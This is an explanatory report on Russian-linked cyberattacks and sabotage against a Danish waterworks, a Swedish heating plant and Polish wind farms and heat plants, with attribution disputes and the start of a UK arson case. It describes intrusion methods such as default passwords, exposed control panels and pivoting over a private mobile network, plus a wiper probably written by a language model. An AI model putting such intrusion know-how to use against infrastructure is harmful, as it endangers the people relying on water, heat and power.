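Denmark's Centre for Cyber Security (CFCS) described the attack on the waterworks within weeks, in *Cybertruslen mod vandsektoren* ("The cyber threat to the water sector"), published in January 2025. The centre said the intruders had manipulated the water pressure. The pressure first dropped, and 450 households briefly lost their supply. It later rose too high and burst a pipe, which left about 50 households without water for several hours. The waterworks noticed quickly and restored the supply.

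The centre wrote that pro-Russian activists had "probably" broken into poorly protected operational technology. It believed they had picked the waterworks for its weak security and had no particular interest in the water sector. It cited the case as an example of how hackers outside the state can serve a state's interests without necessarily working for it, but added that some pro-Russian activists had connections to the Russian state.

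Eleven months later the Danish Defence Intelligence Service (DDIS) went much further. In *Russia is responsible for destructive and disruptive cyber-attacks against Denmark* (2025), issued on 18 December, it assessed that Russia "was behind a destructive cyber-attack on a Danish water utility". It said that a group called Z-Pentest had carried out the attack and "has links to the Russian state". It made the same judgement about NoName057(16), which had flooded Danish websites with traffic to make them unreachable (a denial-of-service attack) before the local and regional elections of November 2025. DDIS described both groups as tools Moscow uses in a hybrid war on Western countries.

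The damage had not changed since January, so the difference lay in what DDIS believed about the group, though it did not say what it had learned. In October, DDIS had already concluded in *Vurdering af den hybride trussel mod Danmark* (2025) ("Assessment of the hybrid threat to Denmark") that Russia was waging a hybrid war against NATO and the West. The December statement presented the two attacks as part of that war.

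The head of DDIS, Thomas Ahrenkiel, told reporters it was "very likely" that the attackers were pro-Russian groups with connections to the Russian state, and explained that this meant "very sure", according to *FE* (2025), a report by the Danish news agency Ritzau. He did not say he was equally sure that a Russian official had chosen the waterworks or had known about the attack beforehand. The written statement that Russia "was behind" the attack suggests more than connections, but DDIS did not identify the part of the Russian state involved or describe the links.

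Euronews' *Denmark blames Russia for cyberattacks on water utility and election websites* (2025) identified the site as the Tureby Alkestrup Waterworks and noted that Denmark had never before publicly attributed such attacks to Russia. Like most of the coverage, it referred to burst "pipes", while the January account mentioned only one. At the press conference, the minister for emergency management, Torsten Schack, acknowledged that the damage was limited but said the attacks revealed forces "capable of shutting down important parts of our society". A single waterworks and some overloaded websites are limited evidence for that conclusion. He had better support for saying that only someone "thunderously naive" would think Danish cybersecurity was good enough. Jan Hansen, who runs the waterworks, similarly advised other companies not to cut costs on cybersecurity, according to Insurance Journal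 (2025).

### Sweden: an unnamed heating plant

Sweden gave the fewest details. On 15 April 2026 its minister for civil defence, Carl-Oskar Bohlin, told a press conference that a pro-Russian group had tried and failed to disrupt a thermal power plant in western Sweden. *Swedish power plant targeted by pro-Russian group in 2025, government says* (Ahlander, 2026, for Reuters) dates the attack to the spring of 2025, while *Sweden foiled pro-Russian cyberattack on thermal power plant in 2025, minister says* (Blackburn, using material from the news agency AFP) dates it to mid-2025. Both reports are based on the same announcement, and they may both be loosely describing an attack in May or June. An attack in March could have done much more harm than one in June, because the plant supplies heating.

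Bohlin said the Security Police had identified the group behind the attack and that it had "connections to Russian intelligence and security services". He didn't name the group, the Russian service or the plant. A Security Police spokesperson told Reuters that the agency no longer had an open investigation, so a Swedish court is unlikely to test the claim.

It is also unclear how far the attackers got. Reuters quoted Bohlin as crediting "a built-in protection mechanism", while he told AFP that "the security systems in place worked". The Record's *Sweden says pro-Russian hackers attempted to breach thermal power plant* (2026) described an attempted intrusion. A firewall may have kept the hackers out, but a built-in mechanism could also be a safety device that stops a boiler from overheating whatever commands it receives, in which case the hackers may already have had access to the controls.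 Bohlin said there had been no *serious* consequences, which would be true in either case.

The minister compared the attempt with the December 2025 attacks in Poland, which hit plants supplying heat to almost 500,000 customers, as Ciobanu reported for the Associated Press. The comparison is reasonable for the type of target. Nobody outside the government can say whether the operations had anything else in common without knowing which Swedish plant the hackers tried to disrupt, or how.

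### How closely the groups are tied to the Russian state

All three governments blamed hackers acting in Russia's interest, and Denmark and Sweden also said the hackers had links to the Russian state. The most detailed public account of such links comes from the United States. On 9 December 2025, nine days before the Danish statement, the Justice Department announced two indictments of Victoria Dubranova, a Ukrainian whom it accuses of working with the groups NoName057(16) and Cyber Army of Russia Reborn (CARR).

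Prosecutors describe the two groups' ties to the state differently. They call NoName "state-sanctioned" and say its members included several employees of CISM, a technology organisation that Russia's president established by decree in 2018. CISM's stated work includes monitoring internet safety for young people. NoName gave volunteers a program that used their computers to attack websites the group's leaders had selected. It published a daily ranking of the most active volunteers and paid the top ones in cryptocurrency.

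CARR, by contrast, was "founded, funded, and directed by" the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, according to the indictment. Someone using the name "Cyber_1ce_Killer", which prosecutors associate with at least one GRU officer, allegedly told the group's leaders what kinds of victims to attack. The group at times had more than 100 members, some of them minors. Prosecutors say its attacks on American water systems spilled hundreds of thousands of gallons of drinking water, less than the Bremanger dam released. Prosecutors also accuse CARR of attacking a meat-processing plant in Los Angeles in November 2024, where thousands of pounds of meat spoiled and ammonia leaked. Because ammonia is toxic, this was probably more dangerous than any of the three Nordic incidents.

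Dubranova pleaded not guilty in both cases, and her trials were due to begin in February and April 2026. News organisations do not appear to have reported a verdict in either. Until a jury has heard the evidence, the charges show only what American prosecutors think they can prove, but no Nordic government has put as much before a court.

The charges seem to settle the Danish question, because prosecutors wrote that CARR was "also known as Z-Pentest". If so, the GRU directed the group that burst the pipe. But on the same day the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and more than twenty partners told a different story in CISA's *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a joint advisory:

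- **Early 2022.** A GRU unit, number 74455, likely supported the creation of CARR, and suspected members of the unit later paid for its denial-of-service tools.
- **Late 2023.** CARR began claiming break-ins at industrial sites, including a European wastewater plant and two American dairy farms.
- **September 2024.** CARR's administrators had become unhappy with the GRU's support and funding. With an administrator from NoName they founded Z-Pentest, which used the same methods but was "separate from GRU involvement".

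The attack on the Danish waterworks came about three months after that split. If the advisory is right, Z-Pentest carried it out without the GRU. The FBI investigated the criminal cases and also co-wrote the advisory, so the contradiction is within the US government's own account. The prosecutors may have treated the two groups as one because their members overlapped. The prosecutors also attribute the Los Angeles attack to CARR, although it happened after Z-Pentest had broken away.

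DDIS could still be right that Z-Pentest has links to the Russian state. One of the group's founders came from NoName, which the agencies that issued the advisory call a covert project of CISM, and another Russian service may have taken over from the GRU. DDIS may also have information that the Americans did not. But such links would not prove that a Russian official ordered the attack.

GCHQ's NCSC was among the agencies that signed the advisory, so GCHQ has endorsed the view that most pro-Russian hacker groups lack direct ties to the Russian government and that only some appear to receive its support.

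### Russia's denials

The Russian embassy in Oslo called Gangås's statement "unfounded and politically motivated" and said PST was trying to prove a "mythical threat" that it had invented in its annual report. Antoniuk reported a longer reply, in which the embassy accused Norway and its allies of waging a hybrid war against Russia through sanctions, arms for Ukraine and allegations of this kind. The embassy also said Norway had ignored repeated Russian offers to cooperate on cybersecurity.

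Sergey Belyaev, Russia's ambassador in Stockholm, dismissed the Swedish accusation as an example of the "'highly likely' principle favoured by Western countries". Russian officials have mocked the phrase "highly likely" since 2018, when Theresa May, then British prime minister, used it to blame Moscow for the nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Ciobanu noted that the Kremlin has also denied carrying out any sabotage campaign in Europe.

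Belyaev's objection about the evidence is reasonable in the Swedish case. Sweden named neither the group nor the plant, so a reader who distrusts the Swedish government has no way to check its judgement. The objection is weaker against the American case, in which prosecutors have named people, described payments and brought a defendant before a judge. The denials also concern only who was responsible. There is little doubt that the attacks at Bremanger and Tureby Alkestrup took place, because the hackers filmed themselves at Bremanger and hundreds of households lost water at Tureby Alkestrup.

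### Why the attackers choose small sites

The joint advisory assesses that the groups choose targets because they are easy to break into, not because they are strategically important, which would explain the attack on a fish-farm dam in Norway. The hackers scan the internet for control screens that staff can operate remotely, then try default or easily guessed passwords. Once in, they record the screen while they change settings, rename devices or switch off alarms. The advisory says they look up the company they have broken into only after disconnecting.

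This explains why the choice of victims looks so random, ranging from dairy farms to oil wells and waterworks. Small operators are often hit because they are more likely to have left a control screen open to the internet and less likely to have anyone watching it. The agencies concluded that the hackers often misunderstand the equipment and cannot accurately predict what their changes will do. That limits them, but someone who changes settings at random on a machine full of ammonia could kill people without intending to.

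Experts differ somewhat on how much skill such attacks take. Pontus Johnson, a professor at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, told AFP that breaking into operational technology "requires a much more competent attacker" than flooding a website, though he added that AI had made it easier. The joint advisory describes the methods as cheap, simple and easy to copy. The skill needed depends on the target. A well-defended plant is hard to break into, but getting into a control panel with a weak password takes little more skill than flooding a website. Bohlin did not explain how the group approached the Swedish plant, so that attempt may have taken a lot of skill or very little.

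The victims could have known about the danger. In May 2024, seven months before the attack in Denmark and eleven before the one in Norway, CISA (2024) and its partners warned that pro-Russian groups were targeting small industrial systems in North America and Europe, including those in water systems and dams. Havtil noted that KraftCERT, a Norwegian cyber response team, had also recommended secure remote access and regular network scans in its 2024 advice to industry.

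Some larger organisations also have weak security. In 2025, NSM tested the office systems of several Norwegian state bodies at their request, and its testers took complete control in the great majority of cases. Office systems differ from the systems that control dams, but the result suggests that larger organisations have escaped serious harm partly because no capable attacker has tried to cause it.

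The Danish Centre for Cyber Security thought Russia was unlikely, under the conditions of early 2025, to launch a cyberattack meant to cause severe and widespread damage in Denmark, but it believed Russian hacker groups were preparing to be able to do so in a crisis or war. Such preparation has to go unnoticed, whereas a group like Z-Pentest draws attention to itself by posting a video. The three Nordic cases are therefore poor evidence of what Russia's best hackers could do.

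### How publicity enlarges a small attack

PST discussed the Bremanger attack in the influence operations section of its threat assessment, although the report has a separate section on cyber operations. It thought the attackers wanted to attract attention and cause unrest, and that they got a good deal of attention by publicising the incident on social media. The Danish centre took a similar view of destructive attacks in general. It expected attackers to care more about publicity than physical damage, and to aim to influence the public and politicians, for instance by weakening Danish support for Ukraine.

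If that is right, an attack can succeed even when it damages almost nothing. The hackers at Bremanger kept water running from a Norwegian dam for a few hours and got a video of themselves controlling it. Viewers could not easily tell from the video how unimportant the dam was. According to the joint advisory, such groups regularly exaggerate or invent attacks, and they repost each other's claims to reach more people.

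Governments that expose the attacks add to the publicity. For this reason, the Danish centre declined to name the groups in January 2025, explaining that they seek coverage in Western media and share the articles. DDIS still named Z-Pentest in December, with good reason, since it could hardly accuse Russia of using the group without naming it. Gangås wanted Norwegians to be prepared, and Bohlin said that Sweden was signalling to attackers that "we see what you are doing". It is doubtful whether such signals deter attackers who want to be noticed. The warnings are more likely to help by persuading owners of other small waterworks to change their passwords.

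Journalists can make the attacks look larger by listing them together. In an article carried by Newsday in April 2026, the Associated Press reported that hackers linked to Russia had targeted "power plants and dams" in Sweden, Poland, Denmark and Norway. Only one of the four cases involved a dam. The Danish target was neither a dam nor a power plant, and the Polish attacks were far larger than the others.

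The three Nordic attacks took place between late December 2024 and the middle of 2025, and the public accusations followed in August, December and April. The same report said that the four governments had issued their warnings "in recent months", which makes the attacks seem more recent than they were. The newest of the three was about a year old when Keast-Butler said that Russia "is scaling up" its activity, so they cannot show that Russia was doing more in the spring of 2026 than before.

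The governments' statements do support the claim that the kind of attack has changed. Gangås said the activity of pro-Russian hackers had changed, and Bohlin said that groups which used to overload websites were now attempting destructive attacks. The joint advisory dates the start of this shift to late 2023, at least for CARR. Bohlin also said that Russian hybrid attacks had become more frequent since the invasion of Ukraine, and PST expected more Russian cyber operations in Norway during 2026. But PST had seen a slight decline in sabotage and disruptive activity across Europe in 2025, the year the hackers opened the valves at Bremanger.

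## What investigators found in the attacks on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked wind and solar farms, two heating plants and a manufacturing company in Poland. The attacks did far more damage than the Nordic ones. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cyber incident response teams, released two technical reports. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published on 30 January 2026, covers the farms, the larger heating plant and the manufacturer. The *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published on 8 August, covers the smaller plant.

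| Target | What the attackers did | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Disabled controllers and communications equipment | Grid operators lost contact with the sites, which kept generating electricity |
| A plant heating almost half a million customers | Tried to destroy data after months of hidden access | Customers kept their heat |
| A manufacturing company | Ran software that destroys files | CERT Polska gave no figure for the losses |
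| A plant heating about 50,000 people | Stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system | A short outage at the plant, while customers kept heat and power |

The attackers did not ask for a ransom, and CERT Polska compared the attacks to arson. It judged from the technical evidence that the same attacker had carried out all the attacks it described in January. When it announced its August report, *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), CERT Polska called the campaign the first purely destructive cyberattack on Poland's energy sector.

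### The wind and solar farms

The attackers targeted the substations that connect the farms to the grid. A substation raises the voltage of a farm's electricity so that it can travel efficiently, and is normally unstaffed. The regional grid operator monitors the site remotely through a controller that sends measurements and receives instructions.

Every site had a device that served as both a firewall and a gateway for remote maintenance. Anyone on the internet could reach its login page, and some accounts needed only a password. CERT Polska could not establish exactly how the attackers got in, because the attackers destroyed much of the evidence when they reset the devices afterwards. It noted that some of the devices had contained known security flaws, some for long periods. It also noted that companies in the industry tend to use the same accounts and passwords at many sites, so a single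 stolen password could have let the attackers into several farms.

Once inside, the attackers found controllers and other equipment that still had the manufacturers' default passwords. They disabled the controllers by corrupting or deleting their software, and locked the owners out of communications equipment to slow repairs. At some farms they also ran a wiper, malicious software that destroys data, on the computer staff use to monitor the substation. They failed to break into a few such computers, which had a different password from the usual one, and left them undamaged.

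Hitachi Energy, which made many of the controllers, said the affected devices ran outdated software behind vulnerable firewalls, with default passwords and without the recommended security features, The Hacker News reported. Hitachi has an interest in blaming its customers, but CERT Polska's findings support most of its account. The findings also show that a flaw in Hitachi's own product would have let an attacker bypass one of the recommended features.

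The grid operators could no longer see or control the farms, but the farms kept producing electricity because wind turbines can run without instructions from the grid operator. CERT Polska thought the attackers had enough access to disrupt generation, but it is not clear whether they tried. Dragos, an American industrial cybersecurity company, could not tell whether they had sent operating commands to the equipment or had only wanted to cut communications, according to The Record's *Cyberattack on Poland’s power grid hit around 30 facilities, new report says*. Dragos added that controlling such systems requires detailed knowledge of how each one is set up.

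The attackers probably lacked that knowledge, at least for most of the farms. Their tools appear to have been partly automated, going through the devices at each site in numerical order and skipping the rest of that part of the network when an attempt failed. This was an efficient way to break equipment at 30 sites in a day, but it was poorly suited to taking control of a wind farm. The attackers had still prepared well. They changed the settings of a substation computer on 8 December, three weeks before the attack, and on Christmas Day they scanned every site that used one make of controller.

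Wind and solar farms are attractive targets for reasons that are mostly not specific to Poland. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy Facilities* notes that such sites are numerous, run on tight budgets and depend on remote access, and that many are too small to fall under security rules written for large power stations. Owners also tend to set up many sites in the same way, so attackers who learn how to disable one can repeat the attack elsewhere.

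### Months inside the large heating plant

A combined heat and power plant produces both electricity and heat. The larger of the two Polish plants supplied heat to almost half a million customers, and an intruder had had access to its computer network since the spring of 2025.

The earliest traces date from between March and May. The intruder moved from machine to machine, mostly during office hours, and took screenshots. Judging by their names, most of the systems whose files the intruder opened belonged to the plant's industrial controls. In July the intruder copied the database that holds the scrambled passwords of everyone on the network. By then the plant's security software had flagged a probable attempt to steal passwords, but CERT Polska did not explain how the plant responded.

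Nothing more seems to have happened until late autumn, when an intruder logged in through remote-access accounts that lacked a second security check. CERT Polska thought this was the same attacker but could not fully confirm it. It based this view on the earlier intruder having stolen passwords without visibly using them and having shown a strong interest in the industrial systems. A thief looking for money would probably have used or sold the passwords sooner.

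Security agencies call it "pre-positioning" when attackers gain hidden access to a system in peacetime so that they can disrupt it in a later conflict. The activity at the Polish plant looked much like this until December, when the attackers used their access even though Poland was not at war.

On the morning of 29 December the attackers used the network's own management system to send a wiper to the plant's computers. Antivirus software did not recognise it, but a second security program had placed decoy files on the machines and blocked the wiper as soon as it began to alter them. By then the wiper had started on more than 100 machines. ESET, the Slovak company whose product was protecting the machines, found that the attackers rebuilt the wiper twice that afternoon and tried again. Those attempts also seem to have failed.

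The defence was only partial. While the wiper was failing on the office machines, the attackers were also working directly on the servers, and CERT Polska found traces of permanent data destruction on disks attached to one server.

Half a million customers could have lost heat if the wiper had worked, but nobody has shown publicly that they would have. The January report gives the attackers' aim as destroying data on the plant's internal network, but CERT Polska (2026) wrote when announcing it that they had intended to cut off heat to customers. ESET found nothing in the wiper that could operate industrial equipment, though it could not rule out that the attackers had other tools for that. Losing its office computers might have forced the plant to shut down, as Colonial Pipeline did in 2021, or staff might have kept the boilers running from the control room.

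### The manufacturer and the wiper written with AI

The manufacturing company had no connection with the energy sites. CERT Polska believed the attackers chose it because it was easy to get into. Its firewall configuration had been stolen earlier and posted on a forum used by criminals.

The attackers used a different wiper there, which CERT Polska named LazyWiper. The team concluded from the style of the code that a large language model (the type of AI behind chatbots) had probably written most of it. The part that overwrites files was laid out differently from the rest of the program and contained nonsensical comments that a human programmer would be unlikely to write. CERT Polska did not identify the model or recover any of the attackers' instructions to it.

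The AI-written part was not very good. It was designed to overwrite about two-thirds of each file, which is enough to ruin the file and seems faster than overwriting all of it. But the way the program handled files made this shortcut considerably slower. A slow wiper gives defenders more time to notice it and disconnect machines, so the attackers would have done better with a simpler program. They apparently did not test its speed or did not care about it.

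DynoWiper, ESET's name for the wiper used at the energy sites, appears to have been written by a person and also contained a mistake, a misspelt folder name. Neither program was sophisticated. The AI probably saved the attackers some time on routine programming, and there is no sign that it helped them break in or understand a power plant. It did make the attackers harder to identify. Investigators often recognise a group by its programmers' habits, but CERT Polska found nothing distinctive in LazyWiper, so it could not use the program as evidence of who was responsible.

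### The second plant

The most serious physical disruption was at the smaller heating plant, and at first nobody there realised it was an attack. Contractors were doing maintenance when the steam turbine stopped at about seven in the morning. The plant's managers assumed one of the contractor's engineers had made a mistake and reported the stoppage to CERT Polska for information only. CERT Polska already knew about similar events elsewhere that day and opened an investigation, which took more than three months.

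Prime Minister Tusk said in January that the attackers had targeted two heat and power plants, as ASIS International's *PM Confirms Poland Stopped Major Cyberattack Targeting its Energy Grid* reported at the time, but the January technical report described only one. The Hacker News (2026) identified the plant in the August report as the other. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* called the attack on that plant "previously unknown", and CERT Polska also said it had not been disclosed before. This is true of the attack's details, though Tusk had already mentioned a second plant.

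The attackers entered the heating plant through one of the wind farms they had already broken into, not through the plant's own internet connection. The farm had a router that communicated with the grid operator over a private mobile network, which uses ordinary phone masts but admits only devices with the operator's SIM cards. Engineers generally regard such networks as safe because outsiders cannot reach them from the internet. The heating plant had a controller on the same network, which it also used to communicate with the grid operator.

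The two sites had no reason to communicate, but the network allowed any device to contact any other. The attackers found the plant's controller from the wind farm's router and, because the controller still had its default password, used it to enter the plant's control system. CERT Polska knew of no earlier attack in which hackers had reached industrial equipment this way. Its surveys indicated that many private networks in Poland had the same weakness, and it believed that networks in other countries did too.

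The wind farm's owner had met the grid operator's requirements for how the farm's controller exchanged data with it. Nobody had set requirements for the router's management interface, which the attackers used to get in. The installer had replaced the router's default password, and CERT Polska never found out how the attackers obtained the new one.

Official advice did not yet reflect these findings either. On 30 July, nine days before CERT Polska published them, the FBI and the US Environmental Protection Agency listed private mobile networks among the options water companies should consider for isolating their equipment, The Hacker News noted.

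The attackers took their time at the plant:

- **18 December.** They began to search the private mobile network and found the plant's controller. They also tried to log in to the plant's firewall, without success.
- **21 December.** On a Sunday, they scanned the plant's internal network. In one part of it they began with the address of the system that staff use to supervise the plant, so they may already have known where the most valuable target was.
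- **25 December.** They connected to three of the plant's industrial controllers, probably to study them.
- **29 December.** They returned at about 5:30 in the morning and stayed until about 10:10.

According to the plant's staff, the attackers switched controllers off and set passwords that kept the staff from restarting them. This stopped the turbine and the equipment that purifies water for the plant's steam system. Staff began repairs at about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network. The staff reset the controllers and loaded backup copies of the programs, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed that nobody could recover the logs. The account of what happened to the controllers therefore depends on the staff's recollections and records of network traffic.

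The attackers also destroyed evidence. They wrecked the controller they had used as a way in, then went back to the wind farm and reset its router and firewall. But the router ran an older version of its software that kept a list of logins after a reset. CERT Polska recovered the list in its laboratory and combined it with the mobile company's records to trace the attackers back to the wind farm. For some steps in that trace, CERT Polska could give only the most likely explanation, because the best evidence no longer exists.

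As far as investigators could tell, the attackers used no malware at the plant. They gave the equipment commands it was built to accept, exploiting the weakness of operational technology described earlier. The pro-Russian groups in Norway and Denmark did something similar, but they posted videos or picked targets at random. The attackers at the Polish plant spent a week studying the equipment and then tried to leave no trace. They almost succeeded, and if the other attacks had not happened on the same day, the plant's records might still list a contractor as the cause.

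### How close Poland came to a blackout

Polish officials described the danger very differently. Tusk said the attack had been thwarted and the system had never been at risk, according to Dragos. A senior minister said Poland had come "very close" to a blackout, as quoted in The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. Technical evidence supports Tusk on the national grid, but "thwarted" does not describe what happened at the 30 substations or to the turbine.

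Dragos put the capacity of the affected sites at about 1.2 gigawatts, or roughly 5% of Poland's total power output, according to ThaiCERT's *Coordinated Cyberattacks Hit Polish Power Plants, Impacting Over 30 Sites*. The percentage implies a total of about 24 gigawatts, which is close to what Polish power stations might produce at a busy hour in winter but far less than they could produce at full power. The 1.2 gigawatts is what the affected sites could generate in ideal conditions. Solar panels produce very little in Poland in late December, so the attackers could not have removed that much electricity from the grid even by stopping every site.

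Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment. When too many power stations stop at once, the grid's frequency falls, and automatic protection may disconnect more stations and customers. Dragos warned that attacks of this kind could severely disturb the frequency, but CERT Polska reported that in this case Poland's power system would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped together. This is plausible because the Polish grid is connected to most of continental Europe, where operators keep enough reserves to cover a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts.

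The two assessments are compatible because Dragos was describing what such attacks could do in general, while CERT Polska was describing what this one could have done that day. Cyber Daily argued that Poland had been lucky. More than half of the country's electricity comes from coal and lignite, and the heavy turbines in those power stations keep spinning for a while when supply drops, which slows the fall in frequency. A country that relies more on wind and solar power has less of this protection. The same attack would also be more serious if it hit several hundred farms instead of 30.

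The threat to heating was more serious than the threat to electricity. People can manage for some hours without power, but a town that loses heating for days in a snowstorm faces frozen pipes and danger to the old and the ill. The attackers failed to cut off anyone's heat at either plant. Security software stopped the wiper at the larger one. The attackers shut down part of the smaller one, but customers stayed warm because the operators reacted quickly and had usable backups.

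British ministers later confused the two threats, even though a full technical report had been public for five months. In the UK government's July 2026 statement, *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions*, they said the attack could have caused 500,000 people to lose electricity. That figure matches the number of customers who depended on the larger plant for heat, and CERT Polska never suggested that half a million people might lose electricity. The ministers got an important detail wrong, but the mistake makes little difference to how reckless the attack was.

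The statement also said the attack had failed. That was a fair description of the larger plant, but the attackers had disabled equipment at about 30 farms, some of it "beyond repair" according to Dragos, and stopped a turbine at the smaller plant.

### FSB or GRU

Almost everyone who investigated the attacks blamed Russia, but they disagreed about which Russian service was responsible.

Security companies group hacking operations by shared tools, servers and habits, and each company names the groups itself. Two groups are relevant here. Cisco calls the first Static Tundra, and others call it Berserk Bear or Dragonfly. The FBI connected it in August 2025 with Center 16 of the Federal Security Service (FSB), according to European Interest's *In 2025, Poland saw a rise in cyberattacks*. Center 16 is the FSB's signals intelligence arm, roughly Russia's counterpart to GCHQ. The second group is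 Sandworm, which Western governments identify as the GRU's Unit 74455. It caused the 2015 power cut in Ukraine described earlier and another in 2016.

ESET (2026) was the first to name a culprit, attributing the attack to Sandworm with medium confidence on 23 January. A few days later, Dragos attributed it with moderate confidence to a group it calls Electrum, which overlaps with Sandworm. On 30 January, CERT Polska disagreed and pointed to Static Tundra.

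CERT Polska examined the computers the attackers had worked through. Hackers usually connect to a victim through servers and routers they have taken over, and the owners rarely know. One server in the Polish case belonged to a programming school for children in Vladivostok, which ESET thought was probably another victim, so the school's location in Russia proves very little. Using commercial records of internet traffic, CERT Polska found more hijacked devices with nearly identical characteristics. The way they communicated largely matched what Cisco and the FBI had published about Static Tundra.

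This method can show whose network of hijacked machines an attacker used. A match is strong evidence if only one group uses that network, and weaker if groups share it or someone else has broken into the same devices. CERT Polska has not published the traffic records, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. The group's past also counts somewhat against the finding, because nobody had publicly accused it of destroying anything before, though it had long been interested in energy companies.

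ESET found that the DynoWiper malware resembled ZOV, an earlier wiper that ESET attributes to Sandworm with high confidence. Attackers had used ZOV against a Ukrainian energy company in January 2024 and a Ukrainian financial institution in November 2025. The two programs select and overwrite files in similar ways, and the attackers spread each one through the victim's own management system. ESET added that Sandworm often attacks energy companies and had spied on Polish ones before, and said it knew of no other group that had recently used wipers in the European Union.

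Similarities between two pieces of malware are most convincing as evidence of a shared author when they include unusual passages of code, but ESET found no such passages. The scripts that spread the two wipers did the same job, but their code was not strongly similar. CERT Polska also compared the malware with Sandworm's older tools and judged the resemblance too general to support an attribution. Companies such as ESET have described Sandworm's methods in public for years, so other hackers could have copied them. The argument that no other group had recently used wipers in the EU is weaker still, because it would count against any group using them there for the first time.

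ESET listed evidence against its own conclusion, above all that Sandworm had usually hidden its attacks in Poland. In 2022, for example, Sandworm made the destruction of data at logistics companies look like the work of criminals seeking a ransom. ESET also limited its judgement to the wiping stage. It had a good view of the wiper because its software was installed on the plant's computers, but it saw little of the earlier stages and did not see how the attackers first got in.

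Dragos helped respond to one of the incidents and has studied attacks on power grids for years. Its conclusion is harder to assess than the others because its report, *ELECTRUM*, leaves out all details from the incident response, according to the download page. The company also emphasised how much the Polish attack differed from Electrum's earlier ones, which had hit control centres and a large substation in Ukraine. Dragos interpreted this as a change of strategy, but it could equally mean that someone else was responsible.

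Both sides could be partly right. ESET suggested that another group might have broken in and then handed the victims over to Sandworm, and it had confirmed a similar handover in Ukraine in 2025. This would explain why the servers point to the FSB and the wiper to the GRU. But CERT Polska found that the attackers had used the Static Tundra network throughout, including when they deployed the wiper and damaged the server disks. If Sandworm took over for the final stage, it must have worked through the other group's machines. Two rival services might cooperate that closely, but the simpler explanation is that the FSB's hackers wrote or obtained their own wiper.

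CERT Polska's case is the better one on the published evidence. The team examined dozens of sites and every stage of the attack, while ESET mostly saw the end of it. However, CERT Polska wrote that it could not determine whether Sandworm had taken part. ESET praised the Polish report but still attributed the attack to Sandworm with moderate confidence in its review of the six months to March 2026, according to *Coraz więcej rosyjskich i chińskich cyberataków na Polskę* ("More and more Russian and Chinese cyberattacks on Poland"), a 7 June article on the Polish site Interaktywnie.com.

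### The official attribution in July

Governments took more than six months to accuse a particular intelligence service. In January, Tusk had said only that Russian intelligence might be involved. On 13 July 2026, the UK and the EU jointly blamed the FSB's Center 16, an attribution that agrees with CERT Polska's. In the European Union's *Cyber / Russia*, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, accused Center 16 of "disruptive sabotage operations" in Poland against targets that included heat and power plants. The Polish government's *Statement on Russian malicious activities in cyberspace* (2026) welcomed the accusation.

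Neither London nor Brussels explained the basis for its attribution. Their agencies may have had intercepted messages or human sources that settled the question, or they may have relied heavily on CERT Polska's work. If they relied on CERT Polska, the official attribution adds authority to the Polish findings but no new evidence. The statements neither mentioned nor ruled out a role for Sandworm.

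On the same day, American and allied agencies published a warning about Center 16 titled *Improve Router Hygiene to Protect Against Russian State-Sponsored Targeting* (NSA, 2026). The signatories included GCHQ's NCSC and Poland's military counterintelligence service. The warning lists Static Tundra, Berserk Bear and Dragonfly as names that companies use for the centre's activity, which supports linking the group of hackers CERT Polska identified to the FSB. It also cautions that these names may not correspond exactly to what the agencies know about the centre. A company may have attributed some operations to "Static Tundra" that did not involve the FSB.

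CERT Polska did not name an attacker in its August report on the smaller plant, and none of the January assessments covered that incident. The evidence still suggests that the same people were responsible. The attackers entered through a wind farm that was part of the main attack, struck on the same morning and disabled some of the equipment in the same way as at the other farms. Kallas also referred to "plants" in the plural, a month before CERT Polska described the second one.

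The sanctions that accompanied the accusation mostly targeted other people. Britain listed three senior GRU officers, alleged cybercriminals and staff of a pro-Kremlin media company. Center 16 was not on the new EU list, according to OCCRP's *Spies, Malware, and Blackouts*.

Russia has not addressed the evidence. Its embassy in Washington did not respond when Reuters asked about the January report, according to an article in ThePrint. In June, President Vladimir Putin called European allegations of sabotage and cyberattacks baseless and said they served to justify Europe's own "aggressive plans", The Record reported.

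Keast-Butler did not mention Poland in her May lecture, perhaps partly because the British government had not yet publicly blamed the FSB. The Polish case supports her warning better than any of the Nordic ones. Hackers broke equipment at about 30 energy sites in a NATO country and stopped a turbine in midwinter, and two governments and a technical investigation have connected them with a Russian intelligence service. CERT Polska called this a significant escalation from anything it had seen before. The attacks are evidence that Russia had become willing to do more harm. But they all took place on a single day, five months before she spoke, so they give little indication of whether such attacks were becoming more frequent.

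## What courts and naval tracking show about sabotage and seabed cables

Hackers can attack a power plant from another country, but someone has to be there to burn down a warehouse or drag an anchor across a cable. Police can therefore sometimes arrest suspects for the kind of physical attack that Keast-Butler called "reckless sabotage", and a trial reveals far more detail than a government statement.

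### The warehouse fire in Leyton

Late on 20 March 2024, Jakeem Rose used petrol to set fire to a warehouse in Leyton, east London. Nii Kojo Mensah livestreamed the attack to Dylan Earl, a 20-year-old drug dealer in Leicester who had organised it. Companies in the building sent goods to Ukraine, including humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment. The fire caused about £1.3 million of damage. Nobody was hurt, although people lived in flats five metres from the warehouse and a lorry driver tried to put out the flames.

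The fullest public account is Mrs Justice Cheema-Grubb's sentencing remarks in *Rex v Dylan Earl and others* (Central Criminal Court, 2025). She found that the Wagner Group had commissioned the fire. Wagner was a private military company with close ties to the Russian state, and Russia's leaders took direct control of it after it mutinied in June 2023. One of its new jobs was to recruit people in European countries to act for Russia.

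Wagner advertised for recruits on Grey Zone, a Telegram channel with more than 500,000 subscribers. The channel published at least eight notices in 2023 and 2024 inviting people in Europe to join the fight against Ukraine's supporters. Anyone interested was to write to an account called Privet Bot. Earl had joined a Wagner chat group on Telegram on 23 June 2023, the day the mutiny began. He was soon in contact with Privet Bot and a second account, Lucky Strike, which offered him money for "missions".

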